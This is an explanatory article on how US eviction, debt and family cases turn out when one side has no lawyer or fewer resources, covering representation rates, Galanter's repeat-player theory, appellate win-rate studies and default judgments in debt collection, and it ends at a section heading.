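# Litigation outcomes when one side lacks a lawyer or equal resources

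## Civil courts in which only one side has a lawyer

Civil courts decide disputes over money, property, housing and family life. They can order one party to pay another, move out, or share time with a child. In the United States, state courts hear nearly all of these cases, most of which are small. *The Landscape of Civil Litigation in State Courts* (Hannaford-Agor, 2019) analyzed more than 900,000 non-family civil cases that courts in ten urban counties closed between July 2012 and June 2013. Debt collection, landlord-tenant and small-claims cases made up 60 percent of the total. In more than three-quarters of those, at least one side appeared without a lawyer.

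In many American civil cases, the plaintiff, who brings the suit, has a lawyer and the defendant does not. Family courts call these parties the petitioner and the respondent. A party without a lawyer is called a self-represented litigant. Researchers have spent decades trying to find out how much this difference in representation alone changes the result. The "merits" of a case are what the law and the true facts support, regardless of who argues them.

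### What the judge leaves to the parties

American courts rely on an adversarial process, in which opposing parties present evidence and arguments and a neutral decision-maker rules on them. The judge does not investigate. If a landlord claims $2,400 in back rent and the tenant has a receipt for $800 of it, the judge learns about the receipt only if the tenant knows it matters and presents it. Legal arguments mostly work the same way, so a defense that nobody raises usually has no effect.

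Each side has to build its own case and find the flaws in the other side's. Courts have relied on the second task more than they tend to admit. Hannaford-Agor's *Reimagining Civil Case Management* describes the old assumption behind their hands-off habits, which was that lawyers would behave competently and that opposing counsel would tell the judge when one did not. When the other side has no lawyer, nobody has that job. A check that relies on an opponent to expose errors or abuse is an adversarial safeguard. AI researchers have proposed similar checks, in which one model argues against another before a weaker judge.

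A judge could make up for the missing lawyer by asking questions, but it is unclear how far a neutral judge may go. Asking a tenant about broken heating helps the tenant, while staying silent helps the landlord. Carpenter (2018) calls the judge's role in such cases ethically ambiguous and says the adversary process is disappearing from state civil courts because most parties there have no lawyer.

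### One eviction, from notice to removal

Suppose a tenant in Memphis, Tennessee, loses shifts at work and falls a month behind on rent. Nonpayment is the most common reason for an eviction case, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026), a research nonprofit. In June 2026, landlords filed 1,114 eviction cases in Shelby County, which contains Memphis. That count comes from *Trends in eviction filings* by the Legal Services Corporation, the nonprofit through which Congress funds civil legal aid. Eviction cases follow broadly similar steps across the country, but deadlines and defenses vary a lot, so the examples below come from several states.

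The landlord first gives the tenant notice to pay within a set number of days or leave. Pew found that, as of 2021, 33 states required five days or fewer. According to the National Apartment Association (2024), a landlords' trade body, tenants in some places can end the case at any later point by paying the rent, fees and court costs. A tenant who doesn't know this may spend the money on moving instead. A flaw in the notice can also defeat the landlord's case if someone spots it.

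If the rent stays unpaid, the landlord files a complaint with the court. Someone must then deliver the complaint and a summons to the tenant, which is called service. The Appeal's *How Eviction Courts Stack the Deck Against Tenants* explains that local law determines whether that person must hand over the papers or may post them on the door. Companies that own rental property typically must appear through a lawyer, which is one reason so many landlords have one.

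Paperwork errors are common in eviction filings. *Making the case for eviction RTC*, a guide for people who campaign for a tenants' right to counsel, cites a New Jersey study of 1,378 filings. (A right to counsel is a law that promises a free lawyer to every eligible person in a given kind of case.) The study found at least one legal deficiency in 69 percent of the filings, while courts issued deficiency notices in 11 percent. Campaigners choose studies that support their position, and some of those deficiencies were probably trivial. But even a deficiency that could defeat the landlord's case does not help a tenant who cannot recognize it.

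In many states the tenant must next file an answer, a written reply to the complaint. Alabama allows seven days, according to Justia's *Eviction Laws and Forms*. If the tenant does not answer or does not appear in court, the court can rule for the landlord for that reason alone, which is called a default judgment. LPE Project's *Who Says Evictions Should Be Efficient* describes default judgments that take seconds and require no evidence, and trials held as little as two days after the tenant is served. In a Massachusetts study cited in the campaigners' guide, researchers interviewed more than 120 tenants who had defaulted. Two of the three most common explanations were that the papers never arrived and that the landlord had told the tenant not to bother going.

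The tenant also has to know which defenses exist. In many states, the warranty of habitability prevents a landlord who lets a home become unsafe from collecting the full rent. Landlords brought 40,000 eviction cases in Essex County, New Jersey, in 2014, and tenants raised this defense in 80 of them. A 2015 report on 297 Baltimore tenants without lawyers suggests that many tenants don't know about the defense. In the report, 78 percent of the tenants described at least one threat to health or safety in the home. Only 62 disputed the case before the judge, and of those with a serious defect at home, 65 percent did not know that they could use it as a defense.

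Many tenants who come to court never argue their case because they settle with the landlord's lawyer in the hallway. The lawyer offers an agreement, the tenant signs it, and the judge approves it, often without reviewing the terms closely. The tenant may have promised payments they can't afford or agreed to move out. Benfer, Hepburn and colleagues, in *A Descriptive Analysis of Tenant Right to Counsel Law and Praxis 2017–2024*, list these hallway settlements among the practices that favor landlords. The local news outlet MLK50 reported that renters in Memphis frequently agree to their own evictions and leave the courtroom without realizing it.

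The hearing itself is short, averaging one minute and 15 seconds for evictions on Oahu, Hawaii, according to Pew. For a 2003 study, also cited in the campaigners' guide, observers watched 763 eviction cases in Chicago. Judges typically asked whether the tenant had paid the rent, but they asked whether the tenant had a defense in only 27 percent of cases. When judges asked, 55 percent of tenants offered a defense, compared with 9 percent when they didn't. The difference is large, though some of it may come from judges asking tenants who already looked ready to say something.

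If the landlord wins, the judgment gives back possession of the home and often adds a sum of money, which can be small. MLK50's *Widowed, betrayed and evicted* (2023) describes a single day in Memphis when one landlords' lawyer won judgments against a new mother who had fallen behind after the birth and a man who owed less than $300. The court can then issue a writ authorizing an officer to remove the tenant. An appeal typically does not pause the removal. Pew notes that to stay during an appeal, families often have to deposit all the rent the landlord claims plus future rent, which a family already behind on rent is unlikely to have.

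### How often each side has a lawyer

In Memphis, 91 percent of landlords and 5 percent of tenants have lawyers, according to a 2023 local report cited in *Legal Assistance for Evictions* (Caspi and Rafkin, 2024). The gap was just as wide in New York City's Housing Court in the early 1990s. *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001) quotes a 1993 estimate that 98 percent of landlords and 12 percent of tenants there had lawyers. A 1986 estimate for the same court was 78 percent of landlords and 21 percent of tenants, so either the gap widened quickly or the groups that made the two estimates counted differently.

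Most landlords in eviction cases have a lawyer and most tenants do not, though national estimates of the shares differ. The most quoted estimate, 83 percent of landlords and 4 percent of tenants, comes from *Eviction representation statistics for landlords and tenants absent special intervention* (2023), a table that the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel (NCCRC) last updated in October 2024. The table averages local studies, in which the share of tenants with lawyers ranges from 0 percent in Maricopa County, Arizona, to 20 percent in Maine. It leaves out places where new programs have recently supplied many more lawyers, and the coalition warns that rural landlords may have lawyers less often. The ten-county court data from 2012–13 put the shares at 80 percent of landlords and 16 percent of tenants. Those data include commercial leases, and business tenants probably hire lawyers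 more often than families do, which may explain part of the difference.

Defendants in debt cases are even less likely to have a lawyer. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports that less than 4 percent of people sued by a creditor have one. The best recent official count of representation by side is in the Colorado Judicial Branch's *Cases and Parties without Attorney Representation in Civil Cases* (2026), which covers cases filed from July 2025 through June 2026. In the county courts, where most civil cases are debt collection and some are evictions, 83 percent of filing parties had a lawyer, compared with 4 percent of responding parties. The coalition's averages for eviction cases happen to be the same.

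In family cases, the National Center for State Courts (2018) found at least one self-represented litigant in 72 percent of cases across 11 large urban courts, but the two sides had much more similar levels of representation. In Colorado, neither side had a lawyer in 68 percent of family cases. Two parents without lawyers may both struggle with the forms, but neither has to face a professional, as a tenant does against a landlord's lawyer.

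| Type of case | Place and period | Filing side with a lawyer | Responding side with a lawyer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction | New York City, 1993 estimate | 98% | 12% | Seron and colleagues |
| Eviction | Memphis (Shelby County), 2023 report | 91% | 5% | Caspi and Rafkin |
| Eviction | US average of local studies, to October 2024 | 83% | 4% | NCCRC |
| Landlord-tenant | Ten urban counties, 2012–13 | 80% | 16% | Hannaford-Agor |
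| Debt | Ten urban counties, 2012–13 | 98% | 16% | Hannaford-Agor |
| Mostly debt, some eviction | Colorado without Denver County Court, 2025–26 | 83% | 4% | Colorado Judicial Branch |
| Family | 11 large urban courts, 2016–17 | 42% | 33% | National Center for State Courts |
| Family | Colorado, 2025–26 | 24% | 26% | Colorado Judicial Branch |

### Why a burglary suspect gets a free lawyer and a tenant does not

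The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to a lawyer. In *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), the Supreme Court held that states must therefore provide a lawyer to anyone who faces a serious criminal charge and cannot afford one. Clarence Gideon had defended himself against a Florida break-in charge and was convicted. He had a lawyer at his retrial, and the jury acquitted him.

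The Constitution does not expressly guarantee a lawyer in civil cases, so litigants have had to argue from its general guarantee of due process, meaning fair procedure. That argument failed in *Lassiter v. Department of Social Services* (1981), in which a North Carolina mother had lost her parental rights at a hearing where she had no lawyer. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court presumed that a right to a free lawyer arises only when a person may lose physical liberty. In other cases, judges must weigh the private interest, the government's interest and the risk of a wrong decision without a lawyer. That risk is an empirical matter, and the Court had little evidence about it. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) points out that the Court found the existing statistical studies "unilluminating."

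In *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), a South Carolina judge had jailed Michael Turner for civil contempt because he had not paid child support. The Supreme Court held that Turner had no automatic right to a lawyer, even though he faced jail, so long as the trial court used other safeguards, such as a form asking about his finances and an explicit finding on whether he could pay. The trial court had used neither, so the Supreme Court still ruled in his favor. The mother had no lawyer either, and the justices worried that providing one only for the father would create an imbalance.

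No state court has recognized a constitutional right to counsel for tenants facing eviction, according to the NLIHC, a housing advocacy coalition. By June 2024, however, 23 states, cities and counties had passed laws to create a right to counsel for these tenants.

England and Wales, by contrast, have a national legal aid scheme that covers parts of civil law by statute. It still pays for lawyers to defend low-income tenants who may lose their homes. It also paid for lawyers in many disputes between separating parents until Parliament withdrew most of that funding in 2013. In 2025, neither side had a lawyer in 47 percent of private family cases, according to New Law Journal's *Call for return of family legal aid as cases rise* (2026).

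### The same case, with and without a lawyer

None of these figures shows that lawyers change results. A tenant who owes three months' rent and has no defense will probably lose with or without a lawyer, and Caspi and Rafkin note that in many places, landlord-friendly laws leave a tenant's lawyer little to argue when the issue is unpaid rent. Greiner and Pattanayak add that a lawyer may make little difference when the issues are simple or the tribunal is easy to use without one.

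Other evidence points the opposite way. A New York City study, again from the campaigners' guide, looked only at tenants whose valid habitability claims legally entitled them to a rent reduction. Between 0 and 3 percent of those without a lawyer got one, compared with about 27 percent of those with a lawyer. Lawyers may have taken the tenants with the best documents, which could explain part of the gap, and nearly three-quarters of the represented tenants still got no reduction. But this is the right comparison, because it tests how far the result depends on having a lawyer when the merits are the same. Ordinary court records are a poor source for it because they often show how many evictions landlords file but rarely how the cases turn out for tenants, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *New eviction report reveals how local laws shape who stays housed*.

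## A lawyer, money and experience as separate advantages

A tenant who gets a lawyer may still face a landlord who has more money to spend on the case or has brought hundreds like it before. People often treat these advantages as one because the same parties tend to have all of them. A national apartment company, for example, has a lawyer, money for litigation and years of practice in eviction court, and most of the tenants it sues have none of these.

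Other litigants have some of these advantages but not others. A surgeon going through a first divorce can afford an excellent family lawyer but may never have been inside a courtroom. A retired couple who act without a lawyer to evict their basement tenant may have little more money than the tenant and no better idea of what to file. A tenant living on disability benefits may have a legal-aid lawyer who has defended tenants in 400 eviction cases in the same courthouse. That tenant has little money and no experience, but could easily be better placed than the couple.

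A party's own experience is a separate advantage from its lawyer's. Anyone who can pay for a lawyer, or who qualifies for legal aid, can use the lawyer's experience. But a large landlord can lose one case without much harm because it has many, and a lawyer can't give a tenant that advantage.

### Galanter's repeat players

The theory that frequent litigation is itself an advantage comes from Galanter's 1974 essay *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, which he described as speculative and tentative. Galanter began his analysis with the parties rather than the legal rules. A "repeat player" has been in many similar cases and expects more, has little at stake in any one of them, and has the resources to pursue its long-run interests. A "one-shotter" goes to court rarely, with a claim that is too large relative to the person's means, or too small relative to the cost of pursuing it, to handle as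 routine business.

The repeat player's advantages start before any dispute. A landlord, for example, writes the lease, demands the deposit, and knows from earlier cases which records a court will want to see. The landlord also already has specialists, so starting another case costs little.

Frequent litigants also get to know the people who run the court. Galanter quotes an observer of a small claims court where the clerk grouped the cases of large creditors so they would not have to come in every day. The clerk also tended to be more receptive to the familiar creditor's version of events than to the debtor's. The observer saw no other favoritism.

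In bargaining, a repeat player has a reputation to protect, which makes its threats believable. A landlord who refuses partial payment today has a reason to keep refusing it. Galanter noticed that a one-shotter can also have an advantage, because they will never deal with the opponent again and can fight as hard as they like without fear of reprisal. But they benefit only if they have the means to harm the other side and the other side believes they will.

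Repeat players can also spread risk across cases. Suppose an injured driver has an even chance of winning $100,000 at trial, and the insurer offers $40,000 to settle. The claim is worth $50,000 on average, but the driver has only one claim and may not be able to risk getting nothing. If a hundred drivers in this position accept, the insurer saves about $1 million compared with trying every case, before counting legal costs.

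The essay also argues that repeat players can influence precedent, meaning the way a court's decision in one case guides later ones. A settlement usually sets no precedent, so a repeat player can settle the cases likely to produce a bad ruling and fight the ones likely to produce a good one. A one-shotter has no reason to care about later cases and will usually take the money. Galanter cites a study of car manufacturers whose dealers sued them under a new federal law. A manufacturer could afford to spend, say, $40,000 of its lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because a favorable ruling would help it in the next dispute. Manufacturers could settle with dealers who had strong cases and go to court against dealers who had weak ones. Published rulings would then increasingly favor manufacturers, even if every judge was fair.

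Repeat players can also lobby for better rules, and they can better judge which rules will matter in practice. They can afford to enforce the rules they like, while individuals often struggle to enforce even a judgment in their favor. In a 1974 survey of individuals who had won cases in two Manhattan small claims courts, only half of those with a court judgment had collected it.

Galanter distinguished repeat players from the rich. People repeatedly arrested for public drunkenness are constantly in court but get almost nothing from it, because they have no resources to bargain with. A wealthy person facing a single criminal charge is a one-shotter. By the same logic, the couple renting out their basement flat are one-shotters, although Galanter's chart of typical lawsuits lists landlords as repeat players. Apartment companies and creditors that file thousands of debt cases fit the theory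 much better.

Galanter expected lawyers to do more for clients who already had the advantage, even though a lawyer, as a repeat player, might even things up for a one-shotter. Advantaged clients buy legal services steadily and in bulk, so they get better records, advice that prevents trouble, and more control over the lawyer. Specialists who served one-shotters tended to have less prestige in the profession and had trouble finding clients, partly because professional rules at the time prohibited advertising.

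### Who wins on appeal

Most tests of the theory have used appeals, probably because appeals courts publish many of their decisions. In an appeal, the appellant asks a higher court to overturn a ruling and the respondent defends it. Appeals courts usually leave the ruling in place, so a party that mostly defends rulings will win most of its appeals even if it is no better at litigation than its opponents.

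To correct for this, researchers calculate a "net advantage," which is the percentage of appeals a type of party wins when it appeals, minus the percentage its opponents win when they appeal against it. Suppose companies bring 100 appeals against individuals and win 30, while individuals bring 400 appeals against companies and win 120. The companies have won 310 of the 500 cases, or 62 percent, but their net advantage is zero because each side won 30 percent of the appeals it brought. If the companies had won 36 of their 100 appeals, their net advantage would be 6 percentage points.

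Songer, Sheehan and Haire (1999), in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?*, applied this measure to a sample of published decisions by the US Courts of Appeals from 1925 to 1988. These courts sit one level below the Supreme Court, and in the sample they upheld 72 percent of the rulings they reviewed. The records rarely showed how rich or experienced a party was, so the researchers sorted parties into four types and assumed that individuals were the weakest and the federal government the strongest.

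| Type of party | Share of its own appeals it won | Share its opponents won when they appealed | Net advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 26.1% | 38.7% | −12.6 |
| Businesses | 30.8% | 33.6% | −2.8 |
| State and local governments | 45.0% | 29.4% | +15.6 |
| Federal government | 51.3% | 25.7% | +25.6 |

Galanter's theory predicts this order. It also held when Songer and colleagues looked only at cases between different types of party. Against individuals, businesses had a net advantage of 6.3 points, state and local governments 19.5, and the federal government 34.5. Some of the government's lead comes from criminal cases, in which convicted people often appeal with little chance of success. But even in civil cases, the federal government had a net advantage of 26.7 points over individuals.

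The governments' lead lasted through the New Deal, the liberal Supreme Court of the 1960s and the conservative turn that followed. Businesses' lead over individuals was much less stable. Businesses were 33.6 points ahead in 1937–45 but 6.4 points behind in 1961–69. Cases between businesses and individuals are the closest match to those between landlords and tenants, so the findings are weaker evidence about housing and debt courts than the overall table suggests.

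State supreme courts show smaller differences. Wheeler and three co-authors (1987), whose work Songer and colleagues summarize, studied 16 of these courts from 1870 to 1970 and found that the stronger party's advantage averaged only about 5 points. Brace and Hall, in *"Haves" Versus "Have Nots" in State Supreme Courts*, examined all 6,750 cases that state supreme courts decided in 1996. They concluded that the context in which a court works strongly influences how weaker parties do there.

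The pattern also appears outside the United States. In England's Court of Appeal, governments had a 25-point advantage over companies, and companies had a 14-point advantage over individuals. Researchers found similar rankings in Canada, India and South Africa. In the Philippine Supreme Court, though, individuals did better than both businesses and governments. The US Supreme Court is another exception. The federal government did best there, but poor individuals had a net advantage over state governments, and results for most parties followed the justices' ideology.

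Songer and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference between the two levels of federal court. The Supreme Court chooses its cases and mostly takes hard ones, in which a judge's own views can decide the result. The courts of appeals can't choose, so they hear many routine cases, and busy judges may rely on the parties to identify the issues. If so, an advantage in skill or resources matters most where judges have the least time. The same may be true of trial courts, since their hearings are so short, but the appeals data cannot confirm it.

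### Lempert's objection

None of this shows that repeat play itself wins cases. Lempert (1999), in *A Classic at 25*, pointed out that neither Galanter nor later researchers had proved it. Governments litigate constantly, but they are also rich, carry moral authority and often choose the judges. Large companies also litigate often and are rich. Isolating the effect of experience would require comparing powerful parties that litigate often with equally powerful ones that don't, and almost nobody had done that. The one attempt Lempert knew of, a study of Russian companies, found no consistent effect of repeat play, but it looked at how companies managed disputes, not whether they won in court.

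Labeling parties as businesses or individuals is also only a rough way to measure litigation experience. When Songer and colleagues checked 50 businesses from their 1988 cases, only 24 had appeared in the courts of appeals during the previous five years. In a similar check of 30 cases, none of the individuals had. *The Two Motifs of Why the Haves Come Out Ahead*, from the same period, defends using organizations to stand for repeat players because individuals rarely have either enough similar cases or enough money to plan for the long run. That description of individuals is fair, but since they usually lack both, comparing them with organizations can't separate the advantage of experience from that of money.

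Songer and colleagues found one sign that experience matters apart from money. Money should help either side in an appeal, but skill at choosing which defeats to appeal helps only the appellant. In their statistical model, each step up by the appellant on the scale from individual to federal government raised the odds of a successful appeal by 39 percent, while each step up by the respondent lowered those odds by only 10 percent.

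Lempert offered a more mundane explanation, based on lawyers' incentives. A private lawyer usually gets paid for an appeal whether or not it succeeds, and so has little reason to talk a client out of a weak one. Government lawyers earn the same salary either way, have too many cases to appeal them all, and look better when they win. They may therefore drop weak appeals without trying to shape the law. The government still benefits from having many cases to choose from, so Lempert and Galanter disagree mostly about whether it is acting strategically. Lempert also suggested that judges tend to share the government's view of the public interest, in which case Galanter's theory would explain less of the government's success.

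Lempert also doubted that win rates show who comes out ahead. If repeat players settle the cases they expect to lose, as Galanter argued, researchers who count only decisions miss those cases. In one study of small claims courts, businesses no longer looked more successful than individuals when the researcher counted a business as winning only if it got at least half of what it had asked for. And a company that wins 90 percent of its claims has still done worse than it should have if 95 percent of them are valid. Lempert still guessed that the "haves" do better in court, but thought that wealth and power were the main reasons.

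### Experience that belongs to the lawyer

Of Lempert's criticisms, the most useful for housing and debt cases was that Galanter and his followers had paid too little attention to one-shotters whose lawyers were repeat players. Lempert cited Yoav Dotan's study of richer and poorer people who challenged public agencies in Israel's High Court. The richer challengers did slightly better, but the difference disappeared when the poorer ones had lawyers.

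Better evidence comes from public defenders, whom American governments pay to represent poor people facing criminal charges. Abrams and Yoon (2007) studied an office that assigned cases to lawyers at random. Veteran lawyers reduced the average sentence by almost 20 percent compared with novices. Money could not explain the difference, because clients could not choose or pay for a more experienced lawyer. The study comes close to a direct test of whether a lawyer's experience matters when the client is poor, although eviction cases involve a different kind of work.

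*Human Capital in Court* (Nelson and Epstein, 2022) reports that result in a study of the same question at the US Supreme Court. Earlier studies had disagreed. In one, experienced lawyers got higher grades in Justice Harry Blackmun's private notes on the advocates but were no more likely to win the justices' votes. Experienced lawyers may also get stronger cases or face weaker opponents, which makes a simple comparison unreliable.

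Nelson and Epstein dealt with the second problem by using only cases against the federal government, whose Supreme Court lawyers are consistently good. Using 1,080 cases from 1980 to 2017, they matched private lawyers who had argued at the Court before with similar lawyers who had not, and found that the experienced ones were more likely to win. Experienced Supreme Court lawyers can charge about 15 times the hourly rate of an average American lawyer, but many take cases for free to build their reputations, which weakens the usual link between experience and a rich client. Matching can only account for differences the researchers could measure, so some of the effect may still come from experienced lawyers picking better cases.

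A lawyer's repeated dealings with the same opponents can also hurt the client, because the lawyer may prefer a quick settlement to a fight. Lempert expected this to happen less often to wealthy clients, who could take their future business elsewhere.

### Landlords' lawyers in Philadelphia

Philadelphia eviction records show that experience in housing court is more concentrated among landlords' lawyers than among landlords. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure Organizes Eviction*, analyzed 755,004 landlord-tenant cases filed from 1969 to 2022. From 1983 on, the ten busiest lawyers for landlords handled an average of 82.2 percent of each year's cases in which the landlord had a lawyer. The ten busiest landlords accounted for only 14.8 percent of filings. Landlords with more than 100 cases sent an average of 78.3 percent of them to a single lawyer. Landlords who have never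 evicted anyone can therefore hire a lawyer who handles evictions regularly, and in Philadelphia any lawyer they hire probably does.

Tenants' lawyers in the city are often repeat players as well. In *How Eviction Court Governs*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) looked at 26,259 cases with a named lawyer on each side. In 58.2 percent of them, the same two lawyers had faced each other within the previous year. When they had not, 17.9 percent of cases ended in a default judgment and 52.9 percent in an agreement that became the court's judgment. When they had met at least six times in that year, the shares were 9.7 percent and 72.1 percent.

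Those agreements were not necessarily good for tenants. Officers served a writ for the tenant's removal in 17.8 percent of cases between lawyers who had not recently met and in 26.3 percent of cases between the most familiar pairs. Most of this pattern faded once Papamichalis and Ruane accounted for the judge and for each lawyer separately, so it probably has more to do with who the lawyers were than with how familiar they were with each other. Knowing a court's people and routines, which researchers call relational expertise, may still help, but these figures don't isolate its effect.

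In *Legal Infrastructure Organizes Eviction*, Papamichalis and Ruane followed 2,091 landlords who switched to one of the ten busiest lawyers for the first time. Compared with the same landlords' other cases, the share ending in an agreed judgment fell by 4.82 percentage points, and the share in which officers served a writ rose by 2.48 points. On its own, this looks like good evidence that experienced lawyers pursue eviction more aggressively.

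The researchers then ran a placebo test, which looks for the same effect where the supposed cause is absent. They examined landlords who kept the same lawyer while that lawyer's caseload grew into the top ten. Agreed judgments fell by 3.26 points for these landlords, about two-thirds of the apparent effect of switching lawyers. Filings by the landlords who did switch had also started to rise before the change, which suggests that they were already using the court differently. Papamichalis and Ruane conclude that the result does not cleanly isolate the new lawyer's effect.

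In a companion study, *High-Volume Plaintiff-Side Counsel and Single-Appearance Eviction Cases in Philadelphia*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) examined 396,163 cases against tenants who appear only once in the records. They defined high-volume lawyers as the busiest tenth of landlords' lawyers in the previous year. Officers served a writ in 21.0 percent of these lawyers' cases, compared with 8.6 percent of the rest. But the rest included landlords with no recorded lawyer, so the comparison mixes having a lawyer with having an experienced one. When they compared cases brought by the same landlord at the same property, the difference in served writs disappeared.

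The two studies don't fully agree, since the one on switching still found more served writs within the same landlord and property. They may disagree because they defined a busy lawyer differently and studied different groups of tenants. In the companion study, defaults were also 3.7 points higher for lawyers ranked just inside the top ten than for those just outside it. High-volume lawyers may therefore make some difference to individual cases, but it is much smaller than the raw figures suggest.

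Landlords did file more cases after they hired busier lawyers. Monthly filings against these one-time tenants rose 2.3 percent after a landlord first used a high-volume lawyer and 5.0 percent after a move to one of the top ten, though here too the trend had often begun earlier. If the lawyers caused even part of that increase, their experience affected both how many tenants had to go to court and how those tenants fared there. The raw default rate was almost the same whichever kind of lawyer the landlord used. Tenants lost by default in 52.4 percent of the high-volume lawyers' cases and 52.8 percent of the others.

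## Default judgments, above all in debt collection

A landlord's lawyer needs no special skill to win by default, because the tenant does not contest the case. Default is often even more common in debt collection than in those Philadelphia eviction cases.

A default judgment has the same force as any other judgment. In debt cases, however, judges usually enter one without deciding whether the debt is valid, whether the amount is right or whether the plaintiff has sued the right person, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020). In a contested case, the judge can still get the answer wrong but has the defendant's evidence to weigh against the plaintiff's.

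*Default Procedures* (2025), a law review article, traces this practice to an unstated assumption that absent defendants have given up their right to a hearing or accepted the plaintiff's case. If that assumption is wrong, courts are enforcing claims that nobody has checked, rather than quickly recording debts that nobody disputes.

### From an unpaid card to a garnished paycheck

Suppose a warehouse worker falls ill and stops paying a $1,900 credit card balance. In Utah, Minnesota and Michigan, about half of debt cases have historically been for less than $2,000, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025). The bank can sue, or it can sell the debt to a debt buyer, a company that pays a fraction of what the borrower owes and then tries to collect all of it. Debt buyers sometimes pay less than one cent on the dollar, so this debt could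 sell for under $19. They bought $6 billion of debt in 1993 and $98 billion in 2013.

The debt buyer's lawyers file a complaint. Suing many people in the same court lowers the cost of each case. Lester Bird of Pew explains in The Journalist's Resource's *Debt collection lawsuits* that in many states the buyer does not have to disclose who sold it the debt or how many times the debt has been sold. The worker may therefore get a summons from a company they have never heard of.

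The summons may also never arrive. In many places the plaintiff can send it by first-class mail to the last known address, without having to check that the address is correct. Some process servers, who are hired to deliver the papers, falsely swear that they did. Lawyers call this "sewer service," and it has led to enforcement actions in California, Illinois and New York. The National Center for State Courts, or NCSC (2015), cites a study of debt cases in Brooklyn and Queens in which servers handed the papers to the defendant in only 6 percent of cases. The share of defendants who knew about the case was probably higher, because some would have received the papers by mail or from a relative.

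Defendants who do get the court papers often have to do more than turn up in court. Many states require a formal written answer by a tight deadline, and some charge hundreds of dollars to file it. Small claims courts usually make the written answer optional. But California generally keeps cases brought by lawyers out of small claims court, so even very small debts go through the regular civil courts. Debt Collection Lab's *One-Sided Litigation* reports that 95 to 99 percent of defendants there have no lawyer, and describes them trying to decode confusing forms.

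If the defendant does not respond, the court enters a default judgment, often for more than the original debt. In one Maryland study, the average defendant owed $2,811 in principal and $512 in interest, court costs and the plaintiff's legal fees. Interest can keep accruing for years. In 2014, a collector in Washington State won a $9,861 judgment over a medical debt. By 2019 the woman who owed it had paid roughly $8,500 and still owed about the same amount, mainly because the state set interest at 12 percent a year.

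The creditor can then garnish the worker's wages, which means the employer sends part of each paycheck to the creditor. Federal law limits this to 25 percent of the paycheck, and four states, including Texas, generally prohibit it for consumer debts. The Pew Charitable Trusts describe a Michigan woman who lost a quarter of her wages for more than eight weeks over a five-year-old utility bill she didn't know she owed.

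Bank accounts often have less protection. Collectors emptied more than 7,500 of 13,000 accounts they garnished in Missouri in 2012. Debt judgments can last at least ten years in 35 states and Washington, D.C., which gives creditors plenty of time to collect.

### How many cases end in default

The Pew Charitable Trusts' 2020 review drew on about 70 studies and on interviews with judges, creditors and consumer advocates. It found that, where data existed, more than 70 percent of debt cases over the previous decade had ended in default. Pew's *To Reform Debt Collection Litigation, Courts Need Better Data* (2022) reported default rates as high as 82 percent.

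Other counts are lower. Temple Law School's *New report identifies practical steps courts can take to reduce default judgments* (2023) covers suits by third-party collectors in Philadelphia, where the court awards the full amount requested after a default. GBH News' *Consumer debt collection cases spike 60 in two years in Mass courts* (2026) describes new data from the Massachusetts courts, which provide the most recent statewide figure.

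| Place and period | Cases counted | Share ending in default | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2006–08 | Suits by debt buyers | 80% | Pew Charitable Trusts |
| Washington State superior court, 2012–16 | Suits by debt buyers | More than 80% | Pew Charitable Trusts |
| Five Colorado counties, 2013–15 | Suits by debt buyers | 71% | Pew Charitable Trusts |
| Philadelphia, 2023 report | Suits by third-party collectors | About 50% | Temple Law School |
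| Massachusetts, 2025 | All consumer debt cases | 56% | GBH News |
| Ten urban counties, 2012–13 | All debt collection cases | At least 24% | Hannaford-Agor |

The highest figures cover only suits by debt buyers, which may explain part of the spread. The ten-county figure is also too low, because some courts recorded a judgment without noting that it was a default. Judgments of every kind made up 51 percent of outcomes in those counties, so the true default rate was between 24 and 51 percent. Dismissals made up 32 percent of outcomes and recorded settlements 11 percent. Judges decided only 5 percent of cases on the merits.

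Some of the cases not counted as defaults were probably unopposed too. Hannaford-Agor notes that creditors' lawyers sometimes ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, against defendants who have not contested the claim. A summary judgment takes more work than a default but is harder for the defendant to undo, so lawyers seek one mainly when the debt is large.

*Debts, Defaults and Details* (Spector, 2011) examined more than 500 consumer collection cases in Dallas County, Texas, and found that default was not the most common outcome. But in *Junk Justice* (Holland, 2014), a study of 4,400 suits by debt buyers, the vast majority of consumers lost by default. National estimates are therefore rough, and Pew found only two states that published any default figures for debt cases in 2018.

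In *Assembly-Line Plaintiffs*, Daniel Wilf-Townsend studied the plaintiffs that file the most suits, using state court cases from 2004 to 2020. He found that most civil suits are debt cases, that defendants rarely contest them and that plaintiffs win the overwhelming majority. *Decreasing Supply to the Assembly Line of Debt Collection Litigation* (2022), a response to his article, accepts those findings but points out that American debt cases have involved mass default and a lack of lawyers since the country's founding.

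A few companies now file a larger share of debt cases. In Indiana, the ten busiest plaintiffs filed 27.7 percent of debt cases in 2019 and 47.4 percent in 2024. In Connecticut, the share filed by the ten busiest rose from 63.9 to 80.2 percent. In the four states with data, the debt buyer LVNV Funding filed 23 percent of all debt cases in 2025, and nearly five times as many cases as in 2019. In Massachusetts, nine companies filed more than three-quarters of the 146,000 debt cases in 2025. The state's total had grown by more than 60 percent in two years.

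Researchers at the National Center for State Courts have suggested that AI may have contributed to the increase by making complaints easier to draft. They pointed to contract cases, which include debt cases and rose 21 percent in 2022 and 15 percent in 2023. But general-purpose chatbots became widely available only at the end of 2022, so they can hardly explain the start of the increase. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the center, told The Journalist's Resource that courts have no real way to track which complaints were drafted with AI.

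Defendants with lawyers default much less often. In 2023, defaults accounted for 52.4 percent of cases where the defendant had no lawyer and 19.7 percent where the defendant had one, according to the Massachusetts Trial Court. This comparison is weak evidence of what lawyers achieve, because people who ignore a lawsuit usually haven't hired a lawyer. The court counted these defendants as self-represented, so the gap partly reflects whether defendants took part at all.

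### Letters that bring people to court

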